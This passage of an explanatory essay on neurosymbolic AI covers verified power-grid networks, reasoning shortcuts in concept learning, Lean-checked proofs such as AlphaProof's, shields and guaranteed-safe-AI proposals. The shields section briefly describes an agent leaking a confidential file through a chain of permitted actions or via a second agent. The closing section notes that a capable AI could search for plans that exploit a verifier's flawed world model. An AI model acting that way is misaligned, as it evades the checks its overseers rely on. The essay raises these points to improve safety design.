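Real grids use alternating current, and their equations are more complicated than p₁ + p₂ = 100. The active power that leaves node i on the line to node j is

P_ij = G · V_i² − V_i · V_j · (B · sin θ_ij + G · cos θ_ij)

where V_i and V_j are the voltages at the two ends, θ_ij is the difference between their phases, and G and B are constants of the line. Because of G, the line loses some energy as heat, so generation has to exceed demand by an amount that depends on all the flows.

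The formula also makes the problem non-convex, meaning that a point halfway between two valid states may be invalid. Under the simplified formula P = sin θ, for example, 0° with no power and 90° with a power of 1 are both valid. The point halfway between them, 45° with a power of 0.5, is invalid because the sine of 45° is about 0.71. This makes finding the nearest valid state much harder than subtracting 1.5 from two numbers.

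Many methods avoid this by having the network predict only some of the values. In the simple example, the network would predict 62 MW for the first generator, and the second would get the remaining 38 MW. Supply then matches demand exactly, but 62 MW still exceeds the first generator's limit. Zhang and colleagues use this approach for full grids. Their network predicts the generator voltages and the active power of all but one generator, and a solver computes the remaining values from the equations. The equations hold whenever the solver converges. The method still handles the limits with penalties, whose weights increase during training if violations persist.

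Training then requires the slopes of the solver's result, and computing them exactly means solving a large system of linear equations at every training step. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate the slopes using only the solver's last step or last few steps. The equation z² = d shows why this can work. Newton's method solves it by repeatedly replacing z with (z + d/z)/2, and for d = 100 it converges to z = 10. If we treat the z before the last step as fixed, the slope of that step with respect to d is 1/(2z) = 0.05, which is also the true slope of √d at 100. For power grids, Zhang and colleagues prove that close to convergence the approximate slopes still give a direction that lowers the loss.

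They report that the trained system is orders of magnitude faster than a conventional solver, produces almost no violations, and finds solutions that cost less than 3% more than the solver's. A 3% gap would still cost an operator that spends $1 billion a year on generation an extra $30 million a year.

*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) enforces the limits as well. An optimisation step looks for the closest settings that meet every constraint, even when a power-flow solver would fail to converge when given the network's output. The paper reports that the method satisfied all constraints in tests on grids with 118 and 9,241 nodes. An earlier method called DC3, which completes the answer with a solver and then reduces violations of the limits step by step, came within 0.11% of the optimal cost but left minor violations. The newer method's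 optimisation step takes time, which reduces the speed advantage of using a network.

The strongest guarantee applies to a simplified problem. Direct-current optimal power flow, despite its name, is an approximation for alternating-current grids. It ignores losses, treats voltages as constant and replaces sin θ with θ, where θ is the phase difference across a line. This makes the equations linear and, with suitable cost functions, the problem convex. *Loop-OPF* (2026) proposes a network that refines its answer in a loop, and proves that if the loop converges, the result meets all the constraints at the lowest possible cost. This guarantee doesn't depend on training, which affects only how fast the loop converges. A control program can check whether the loop has converged and use an ordinary solver if it hasn't. But settings that are optimal in the simplified problem may violate a limit on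 the real grid, because the approximation introduces errors. At a phase difference of 30°, for example, it overestimates sin θ by about 5%.

### Proving a limit on the violations

A verifier can also examine a network that has no repair step. Such a network will almost never balance supply and demand exactly, so the verifier should instead bound its worst violation. Suppose our network always assigns 62% of demand to the first generator and 41% to the second. Supply then exceeds demand by 3%, which is at most 3.15 MW when demand is between 95 and 105 MW. A verifier could prove that the excess never goes above 3.2 MW, but it would find a counterexample to a limit of 3 MW.

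The benchmark ml4acopf, which Ladner and colleagues include in VNN-COMP 2026, applies this question to nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 adjustable numbers. Each of its 69 instances starts from a set of loads for which a valid solution exists. The verifier must show that violations stay within a tolerance for all loads close to these. The instances cover four types of constraint: power balance at each node, line limits, generator limits and voltage limits.

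The standard format for specifications had no sines or cosines, so the benchmark's developers put the physics into the network. The first part predicts the settings, and the second computes how far they violate the constraints. A verifier therefore has to bound sines, cosines and products as well as ReLU neurons. It cannot split a sine into two straight pieces, as it can with a ReLU, but it can divide the sine's input range into smaller parts where straight lines fit more closely. With an average time limit of ten minutes per instance, the results were:

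| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| n2v | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developers chose the load ranges and tolerances so that a simple search would not find a violation. The six counterexamples are therefore failures that such a search missed. The best tool's near-perfect score is impressive given the complicated formulas, but the developers chose the tolerances to test verifiers, and a grid operator might need stricter ones.

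The proofs also cover only loads near the chosen starting points. The developers acknowledge that their changes to the loads do not exactly match physical laws, so some of the cases might never occur on a real grid. The verified network also includes the constants G and B of every line, so if a storm takes out a line, the proof no longer applies to the remaining grid.

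## Digit sums and driving decisions: right answers from wrong concepts

The rules for road scenes and power grids apply to quantities whose meaning is already fixed, because people labelled the boxes in the dashcam videos and the megawatt is a standard unit. Labelling every concept is expensive, though, so researchers often train neurosymbolic systems on final answers alone. For example, they might give a system road images, the correct decision to stop or go, and a rule that connects the two through concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian". The network then has to learn what these concepts look like without labels for them. It can make the right decisions and satisfy the rule even if its "red light" concept doesn't correspond to actual red lights.

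### Learning digits from their sum

The standard test problem is MNIST-Addition. Each example consists of two images of handwritten digits and their sum, such as a 3, a 5 and the label 8. The system has a rule for addition but no labels for the individual digits.

DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, can express such problems. A neural network gives each image a probability for every digit, and the program computes

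P(sum = s) = total of P(first digit = a) · P(second digit = b) over all pairs with a + b = s

Suppose the only digits are 0 and 1. The network thinks that the first image is a 0 with probability 0.9 and the second is a 1 with probability 0.8. There are two ways to get a sum of 1:

P(sum = 1) = 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74

If the label is 1, the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the right sum. If p is the first probability and q is the second, then P(sum = 1) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which has a slope of 2q − 1 = 0.6 for p and 2p − 1 = 0.8 for q. Raising q by 0.01 therefore raises P(sum = 1) by 0.008. Training continues this calculation back through the network's layers, so the network learns to recognise digits that nobody has labelled.

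Now suppose training starts from p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. The probability of a sum of 1 is again 0.74, but both slopes are negative, so training pushes the network towards reading the first image as 1 and the second as 0. Both readings give a sum of 1, so other examples are needed to show which is right.

### When a swap fits the data

Whether they can depends on the rule. The table compares two kinds of label for a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. "Exclusive or" is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

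| True digits | Network reads | True exclusive or | From the reading | True sum | From the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With exclusive or, the swapped network is right in all four cases, so more data would not help. With sums, it is right only for unequal pairs, so a single pair of zeros labelled 0 rules out the swap. Equal pairs also identify the digits when there are ten of them, because two equal digits that sum to 14 must be sevens. Marra and colleagues describe a harder task, where the only information is that the digits in the first two images add up to the digit in the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies that rule.

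Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible with concepts that differ from the true ones. They also show how to count shortcuts, assuming that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label. Let α be a way of reading, which turns the true concepts g into the concepts α(g) that the network reports. It fits the data if

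rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every combination g in the training data

The correct reading always fits, and every other α that fits is a shortcut. If the training data contain all combinations and the network can represent any α, it may replace each combination with any combination that has the same label. A label with M combinations allows Mᴹ such replacements, and the total number of readings is the product over all labels. Exclusive or of two digits, each 0 or 1, has two combinations per label, so there are 2² · 2² = 16 readings, 15 of them shortcuts. For sums of two digits from 0 to 9, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings.

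These numbers are large because a network that processes both images together can classify a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. If it must process each image separately with the same weights, the only shortcut left for exclusive or is swapping 0 and 1, and there are none for sums.

The experimental results match the theory. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog and two other systems, one based on semantic loss and one on fuzzy logic (Logic Tensor Networks), until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each. On digit sums with all 100 pairs, 83% to 100% of the models learned a shortcut when the network saw both images together, and none did when it read them separately. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that the problem affects any system whose rules allow wrong concepts to produce the right answer and whose training objective doesn't measure concept quality.

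### Correct sums, wrong digits

Separate reading is no longer enough when the training data leave out many combinations. A harder version of the task, MNIST-EvenOdd, uses only 16 of the 100 pairs, which give eight equations:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

If the network reads every digit as the one five places away (0 as 5, 5 as 0, 1 as 6), all eight sums are still right. For example, 4 + 8 becomes 9 + 3. There are other shortcuts. If the network reads 8 as t, it must read 4 as 12 − t, 6 as t − 2, 0 as 8 − t and 2 as 10 − t to get the first line right. These are all digits when t is from 3 to 8, so the even digits have six possible readings. The odd digits also have six, which makes 36 combinations, only one of which is correct.

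Marconato and colleagues measured how well the systems predicted both sums and digits using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. DeepProbLog scored 85.1% on the sums and 0.1% on the digits. The other two systems scored over 98% on the sums and at most 0.3% on the digits.

A driving system can have the same problem. Suppose it must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes each for the other still makes the right decision for every image, even if the training data include every combination of pedestrians and lights. The confusion becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency but must not endanger pedestrians. In an emergency, the ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving.

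In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that shortcuts also undermine formal verification. A verifier might prove that a car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian. If the network reports pedestrians as something else, the proof is still valid but doesn't show whether the car stops for them.

The 2023 experiments included a real driving dataset, BDD-OIA, with 16,000 training images. Each has labels for 21 concepts, such as "green light" and "road clear", and for four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The researchers could therefore withhold the concept labels during training and use them to check the result.

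| Training | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| The same, with an entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| DeepProbLog, action and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| The same, with an entropy penalty | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Network trained on concept labels only, then rules | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| CBM-AUC, a concept bottleneck model | 70.8% | 62.1% |

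The entropy penalty discourages the network from using some concept values far more often than others. Even with all the concept labels, no method got far above 60% on the concepts, so many of them are hard to recognise. Some of the labels are also wrong, especially those for turning left. So only the gap of about 21 points between the first and third rows is evidence of shortcuts. A team that chose its model by the action score alone would pick the one in the second row, which has the second-lowest concept score.

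### Labels for the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use these labels to train a network that predicts the concepts. A second model then computes the answer from these predictions. If the network wrongly predicts a red light, a user can correct that prediction and get a new answer.

Unlike in DeepProbLog, the second model usually learns from data too, which makes concept labels even more important. If the first network swaps 0 and 1, the second can learn to swap them back, so even a pair of zeros no longer rules out the swap. CBM-AUC, the version in the table, also learns some concepts without labels and uses them in its decision, so a user can't trace that decision entirely to concepts with a known meaning.

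Labelling everything is often too expensive, so it would help if a few labels were enough. For the eight equations above, labels for the digits 4 and 9 should be. Once the network reads 4 correctly, 4 + 8 = 12 fixes 8 and 4 + 6 = 10 fixes 6, and these two in turn fix 2 and 0. The 9 does the same for the odd digits. Marconato and colleagues tried this, alone and with other remedies, and got the following F1 scores for the digits:

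| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| Labels, entropy penalty and reconstruction | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

In reconstruction, a second network has to redraw the images from the first network's predicted digits and some information about handwriting style. This is difficult if the first network predicts the same digit for a 2 and a 4.

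The labels alone helped little, although in theory they rule out every reading except the correct one. Training often ended in a poor solution that used only a few of the ten digits, which the entropy penalty discourages. For Logic Tensor Networks, the researchers had also given the labels a very small weight because they interfered with the rest of the training. Ruling out every shortcut in theory therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the right concepts.

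### More tasks and more models

A second task can sometimes replace concept labels. In another experiment, the training pairs were 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 still gets the correct sums of 1, 2 and 4. If it must also predict the products, this reading fails, because it gives 1 · 1 = 1 for the pair 0 and 2, whose product is 0. With sums alone, all three systems scored 0.0% on the digits. They scored between 37.6% and 78.1% with products alone, and at least 98.3% with both.

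The result is impressive for a remedy that needs no labels for individual digits. The remedy depends on a second task that uses the same concepts in a different way, which is easy to find in arithmetic. For the driving system, decisions recorded in ambulances could separate pedestrians from red lights, but someone would have to collect those decisions.

Another approach is to train several networks and see where their outputs differ. With exclusive or, one network may learn to read the digits correctly and another may learn to swap them. For the images 0 and 1, the first outputs (0, 1) and the second outputs (1, 0). Both give the correct answer, but averaging their outputs gives each image a 0.5 probability of being either digit, which shows that the data don't determine what the digits are. As with the distant traffic light, the system has to average whole combinations, because multiplying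 the separate probabilities would lower the probability of the correct answer from 1 to 0.5. A single DeepProbLog network treats the concepts as independent, so it can't represent this uncertainty without fitting the labels worse.

Engineers can use such an ensemble to decide which concepts to label first, but it doesn't determine which reading is right. It can also miss a shortcut that every network has learned, because the networks will agree with each other, as they would if they all classified pedestrians as red lights.

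Engineers can also let a pretrained model supply the concepts. "Label-free" concept bottleneck models use language and vision-language models to propose concept names and connect them to a network's internal representations, so nobody has to label images. Marra and colleagues warn that this may carry over mistakes in meaning from the pretrained models. If such a model associates "pedestrian" with pavements, for instance, the new system may report pedestrians on an empty street. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can also write the rules, though people still had to give them the name and meaning of every variable in that study.

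### Testing the rules before training

Ideally, we would know before training whether the rules can determine what each network output means. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) turns this into a search problem. Given the rules and the intended meaning of each output, a solver searches for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules. If there is none, the rules determine the meanings uniquely.

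Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped can miss other meanings that fit the rules. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the outputs could also mean 1, 2 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1. In general, deciding whether the meanings are unique is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. On eight benchmarks, however, the solver took about half a second or less.

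When the solver finds a shortcut, a repair program picks one output that the shortcut gets wrong and sets that output to its intended meaning. It repeats this until only the intended meanings remain. The table shows the number of shortcuts when several outputs may share a meaning and when each must have its own. The repairs are for the case where outputs may share a meaning.

| Benchmark | Outputs | Shortcuts, shared meanings allowed | Shortcuts, all meanings different | Outputs fixed by the repair |
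|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

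The 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd match the calculation above, but the 2023 paper counted 49 readings instead of 36. The only shortcut with ten different meanings moves every digit by five places.

For arithmetic, fixing one or two meanings is enough. For BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix all 21, which in practice means labelling every concept. This may overstate the difficulty, because Takemura and colleagues represented each of the last four benchmarks by only two to eight made-up examples, and adding examples can only remove shortcuts. The program also doesn't search for the smallest repair, and on CLE4EVR, choosing outputs at random succeeded in 80% of attempts where the systematic version failed. Even so, the driving rules clearly constrain concepts much less than sums do, because many of them treat several concepts alike, as interchangeable reasons to stop.

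### Explainable by design

Supporters of neurosymbolic systems often describe them as explainable by design, because a user can follow each answer back through the rules to named concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) attributes part of this reputation to a belief that concepts become understandable because they comply with the rules. But concepts learned through shortcuts also comply with the rules. A car that has confused pedestrians with red lights will stop for a pedestrian and give a red light as the reason. This explanation is faithful to the rule-based part of the computation, because changing "red light" to "no" would have changed the decision, but there is no red light in the scene. A passenger would notice the error, but an investigator who has only the car's log would not.

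The readable pneumonia model didn't have this problem, because "asthma" came from the patient's record, not from a network. Marra and colleagues regard neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design, provided the reasoning isn't too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. Whether the second condition holds depends on the particular trained network, so the design alone can't ensure it.

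Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 overview that a shortcut does no harm if a system only has to give correct answers that obey the rules it was trained with. A developer who wants to offer explanations, prove properties of the concepts or reuse them under new rules should compare the network's concepts with labels on images it has not seen. This takes far fewer labels than training does, but the test images must include cases that distinguish the concepts, such as a pedestrian at a green light.

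## Mathematical proofs and agents' actions: checking each output

Verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than today's language models. For larger networks, engineers can check each output instead of proving properties of the network itself. This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct by multiplying, regardless of how the answer was found.

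### A network that proposes and a kernel that checks

Mathematical proofs suit this approach because a computer can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks whether a proof is valid.

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair (p, q), where p proves P and q proves Q. To prove "if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold", we write a function that takes any such pair and returns (q, p). Lean's kernel checks that the first part of the result proves Q and the second proves P. If the function returned (p, q) instead, the kernel would reject it.

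People usually build longer proofs with tactics, short commands that each construct a part of the proof. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, does the same. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it works:

1. A network with 3 billion adjustable numbers reads what is known so far and what remains to be proved. It suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left.
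2. Lean tries each tactic, and the system discards those that fail.
3. A search program continues from the most promising positions.
4. When a proof is complete, Lean checks it again from the beginning. A further check makes sure that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The last step is necessary because the search temporarily treats unfinished parts as proven.

The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. Then a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. The network trained on the attempts that Lean accepted, so people didn't have to check them. The translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs), and the main training took another 80,000.

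More computing per problem also helps. In the most expensive setting, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem and trains on them before trying the original again. The table shows how many problems it solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry) and from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates:

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
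|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a second system solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives their joint score as 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so a language model proposed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Wrong answers used computing time but couldn't lead to a false proof.

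### What a formal proof guarantees

If the kernel has no errors, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what its author meant.

Suppose an exercise reads, "Let x be a number with x + 5 = 3. Prove that x² = 4." The right x is −2. If the translator declares x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), no such x exists, and any statement about every x with an impossible property is automatically true. Lean would then accept a proof that x² = 4, but also a proof that x² = 7. Both proofs would be logically valid, and the mistake is in declaring x a natural number.

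Such mistakes are common when a network does the translating. Before the 2024 contest, Hubert and colleagues had experts check one translation of each of 50 olympiad problems, and 60% were correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra but 33.3% in combinatorics. For the contest, experts translated the problems by hand. Wrong translations do little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still something to prove or disprove.

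During development, the researchers also used AlphaProof to test whether a translation was equivalent to an expert's version. When there is no expert's version, someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

### Proofs in plain language

At the 2025 olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores without Lean. Each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so people had to grade them. Three former medallists graded the proofs from OpenAI's model, and the olympiad's own graders marked those from Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and team members described this to Scientific American as a step towards fixing AI's tendency to make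 things up. The company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle, which uses Lean, also solved five problems.

Unlike olympiad problems, research problems have no model solutions for graders to compare proofs with. OpenAI shared attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review.

Checking AI-generated proofs became a practical problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*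 (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further papers used. Lean would not have accepted the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

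Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the error rate, since few people had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified.

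OpenAI could have published only verified results, as at least one mathematician suggested afterwards. It had released ten results in August, and Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. But formalising a result can be a large project. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of an OpenAI proof about distances between points, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Lean's library did not yet contain a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite, so the Lean proof had to derive it.

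The effort needed to check a proof varies a lot. OpenAI also claims to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model needed 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

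A formal proof also doesn't make an argument understandable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Checking the proof in Lean could establish that the result is right, but he still wouldn't understand why it is right.

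### Scale or symbolic parts

These results are relevant to an old dispute about whether reliable AI needs symbolic parts, such as Lean, or only larger networks with more training.

Chiatti and colleagues take the first position. They cite a finding that the same geometry that lets networks generalise by similarity also makes interference, forgetting and false recall inevitable. They conclude that symbolic approaches to assurance will remain essential, and AlphaProof is one of their main examples. One of them, d'Avila Garcez (2025), adds in *Neurosymbolic AI* that a network's small errors accumulate as it reasons, whereas an exact rule works as well at the thousandth step as at the first. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, a proof of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of being free of errors.

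The best-known case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argues that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. Progress in mathematics since 2025 fits his argument well. Models writing in plain language scored higher at the olympiad than AlphaProof had a year earlier, and then moved on to research problems. The calculation with 1,000 steps assumes that a model never notices its own mistakes, but models that reread and correct their work can do much better. It now seems hard to maintain that a network needs a symbolic part to find difficult proofs.

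The case for symbolic parts is stronger when it comes to knowing which of a model's proofs are right. The October manuscripts all came from one model, but readers could rely more on those with a Lean proof. Chiatti and colleagues' premises don't fully support their conclusion, though. If networks inevitably make some errors, something has to check them, but the checker could be a person or a second network. People are slow, and a second network may make the same mistakes as the first. A symbolic checker is better than either when someone can state the requirement exactly, which nobody can do for most of what people ask language models.

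AlphaProof doesn't clearly belong to either side, since it used a proof checker and an enormous amount of computing. Sutton's essay also counts search, which AlphaProof relies on, among the methods that scale.

### Shields

A faulty proof does no harm if Lean rejects it, but a car collision can't be undone, so an agent's actions have to be checked before they are carried out. A component called a shield does this by comparing each proposed action with a formal rule and blocking or replacing the unsafe ones.

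Suppose a network drives a car and makes a decision every second. The car travels at v = 20 metres per second and can brake at a = 5 metres per second squared, so it needs

stopping distance = v² / (2a) = 400 / 10 = 40 metres

An obstacle is 45 metres ahead, and the network's output would keep the car at its current speed for another second. That would leave 25 metres, less than the 40 the car needs to stop, so the shield brakes now. The car stops 5 metres before the obstacle.

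The rule is that the distance ahead must never be less than the stopping distance. The shield permits an action only if the rule will still hold afterwards. It can always apply full braking instead, because each metre travelled while braking this way shortens the stopping distance by one metre. So if the rule holds at the start, it holds at every later moment, whatever actions the network outputs. The proof is a few lines long and applies to a network of any size.

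It also depends on the numbers that go in. Marra and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. If those assumptions are wrong, the car can crash even though the shield applies its rule correctly. If the obstacle is really 35 metres away and the sensor reports 45, the shield brakes at the same moment as before, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. If the distance is right but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second.

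Engineers can allow for such errors if they know the maximum error. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 metres, the shield subtracts 10 metres from every reading, so it permits another second at full speed only when the sensor shows at least 70 metres instead of 60. As a result, the car usually brakes earlier than necessary. If the limit on the sensor's error holds only with some probability, so does the guarantee. Looking further ahead makes the calculation much harder, especially when other road users can move, because the possible sequences of events multiply, as they do with the pilot's choices in VerticalCAS.

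A shield can also work during training, when a network that learns by trial and error would otherwise try dangerous actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks such as keeping a water tank from running dry or overflowing. Their shielded learners obeyed the rules throughout training and often learned faster, because they spent no time on forbidden actions. The simulations were small and had known rules of motion, so we can't infer from them how well shields would work with camera input or in traffic.

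Engineers also have to decide what the network should learn when the shield overrules it. Suppose the network proposes to speed up and the shield brakes instead. If the network gets the reward for a safe stop, it may learn that proposing to speed up is harmless. It will then depend on the shield, so removing the shield would be dangerous. Penalizing the network for each overruled proposal avoids this, but may make it more cautious than necessary.

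Marra and colleagues note that software actions can affect the world too. A shield could easily enforce "never delete files outside the project folder" by inspecting each command. But two permitted actions can be harmful together. An agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and send email can leak the file by reading it and then emailing its contents. To prevent this, the shield needs a rule that covers the agent's whole history of actions, such as "send nothing to outsiders after reading a confidential file". Even this rule fails if the agent passes the contents to a second agent that is allowed to send email.

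### Output that follows a grammar

Language models often have to produce text in a fixed format, for example when another program will read it. A grammar specifies exactly which texts are allowed. A language model writes one token at a time, so a program can block every token that would make an allowed text impossible, and the model chooses among the rest. With this method, called constrained decoding, the finished text always follows the grammar. When OpenAI introduced such a feature in August 2024, it reported that training alone had brought a model to 93% on its test of complicated formats, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

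The right format doesn't ensure the right content, and blocking tokens can even change the answer. Suppose a form accepts only "approve" or "reject". Without this restriction, a model would write "approval would be a mistake" with a probability of about 90% and "reject" with a probability of 10%. If it begins with "appro", the grammar allows this because "approve" starts the same way, but then only "ve" can follow. The system therefore outputs "approve" in about 90% of cases, although both of the unrestricted answers were rejections.

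A better method would compare the probabilities of complete answers. If the model follows "appro" with "ve" only 1% of the time, "approve" has a probability of 0.9% and "reject" has 10%, so "reject" gets 92% of the probability among allowed answers. A constraint layer makes this comparison exactly, but a language model can continue a text in so many ways that programs usually have to approximate the comparison.

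### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend this kind of checking to AI systems with much wider effects. Their framework has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world and what is uncertain about this
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
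- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not

The car's shield is a small example. Its world model is the braking formula and the limit on sensor error, its specification is "no collision", and the verifier's proof is the argument about stopping distances.

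Critics doubt that anyone can validate a world model for the cases that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that many of the feared threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new drug harms nobody, for instance, we would need a model of the human body that no one has. We can test a world model against data, but then the guarantee is only as good as the tests, and a proof was supposed to improve on testing. A capable AI system makes this worse because, if it searches for plans that the verifier accepts, it may find exactly those where the model is wrong, much as an attacker finds the images that a classifier gets wrong.

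Supporters reply that a world model need not be exact. It can give ranges, such as braking between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, and the guarantee holds as long as reality stays within them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they differ. This works well for a car that can stop, or for a power grid whose physics engineers know well, but poorly for the drug, because the first sign of an error may be the harm itself. Supporters also argue that people can read and criticise an explicit model, which they can't do with assumptions hidden in a network's weights. That is an advantage, but a model that people can read may still be wrong.

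Progress in 2025 and 2026 has been uneven across the three parts. Verification has advanced most, because AI systems now write long formal proofs that a small kernel can check, which removes much of the labour that formal methods required. Drafting specifications has also become easier. Bortolotti and colleagues found that language models often wrote formulas similar to those of experts, though the results depended on how detailed the description was.

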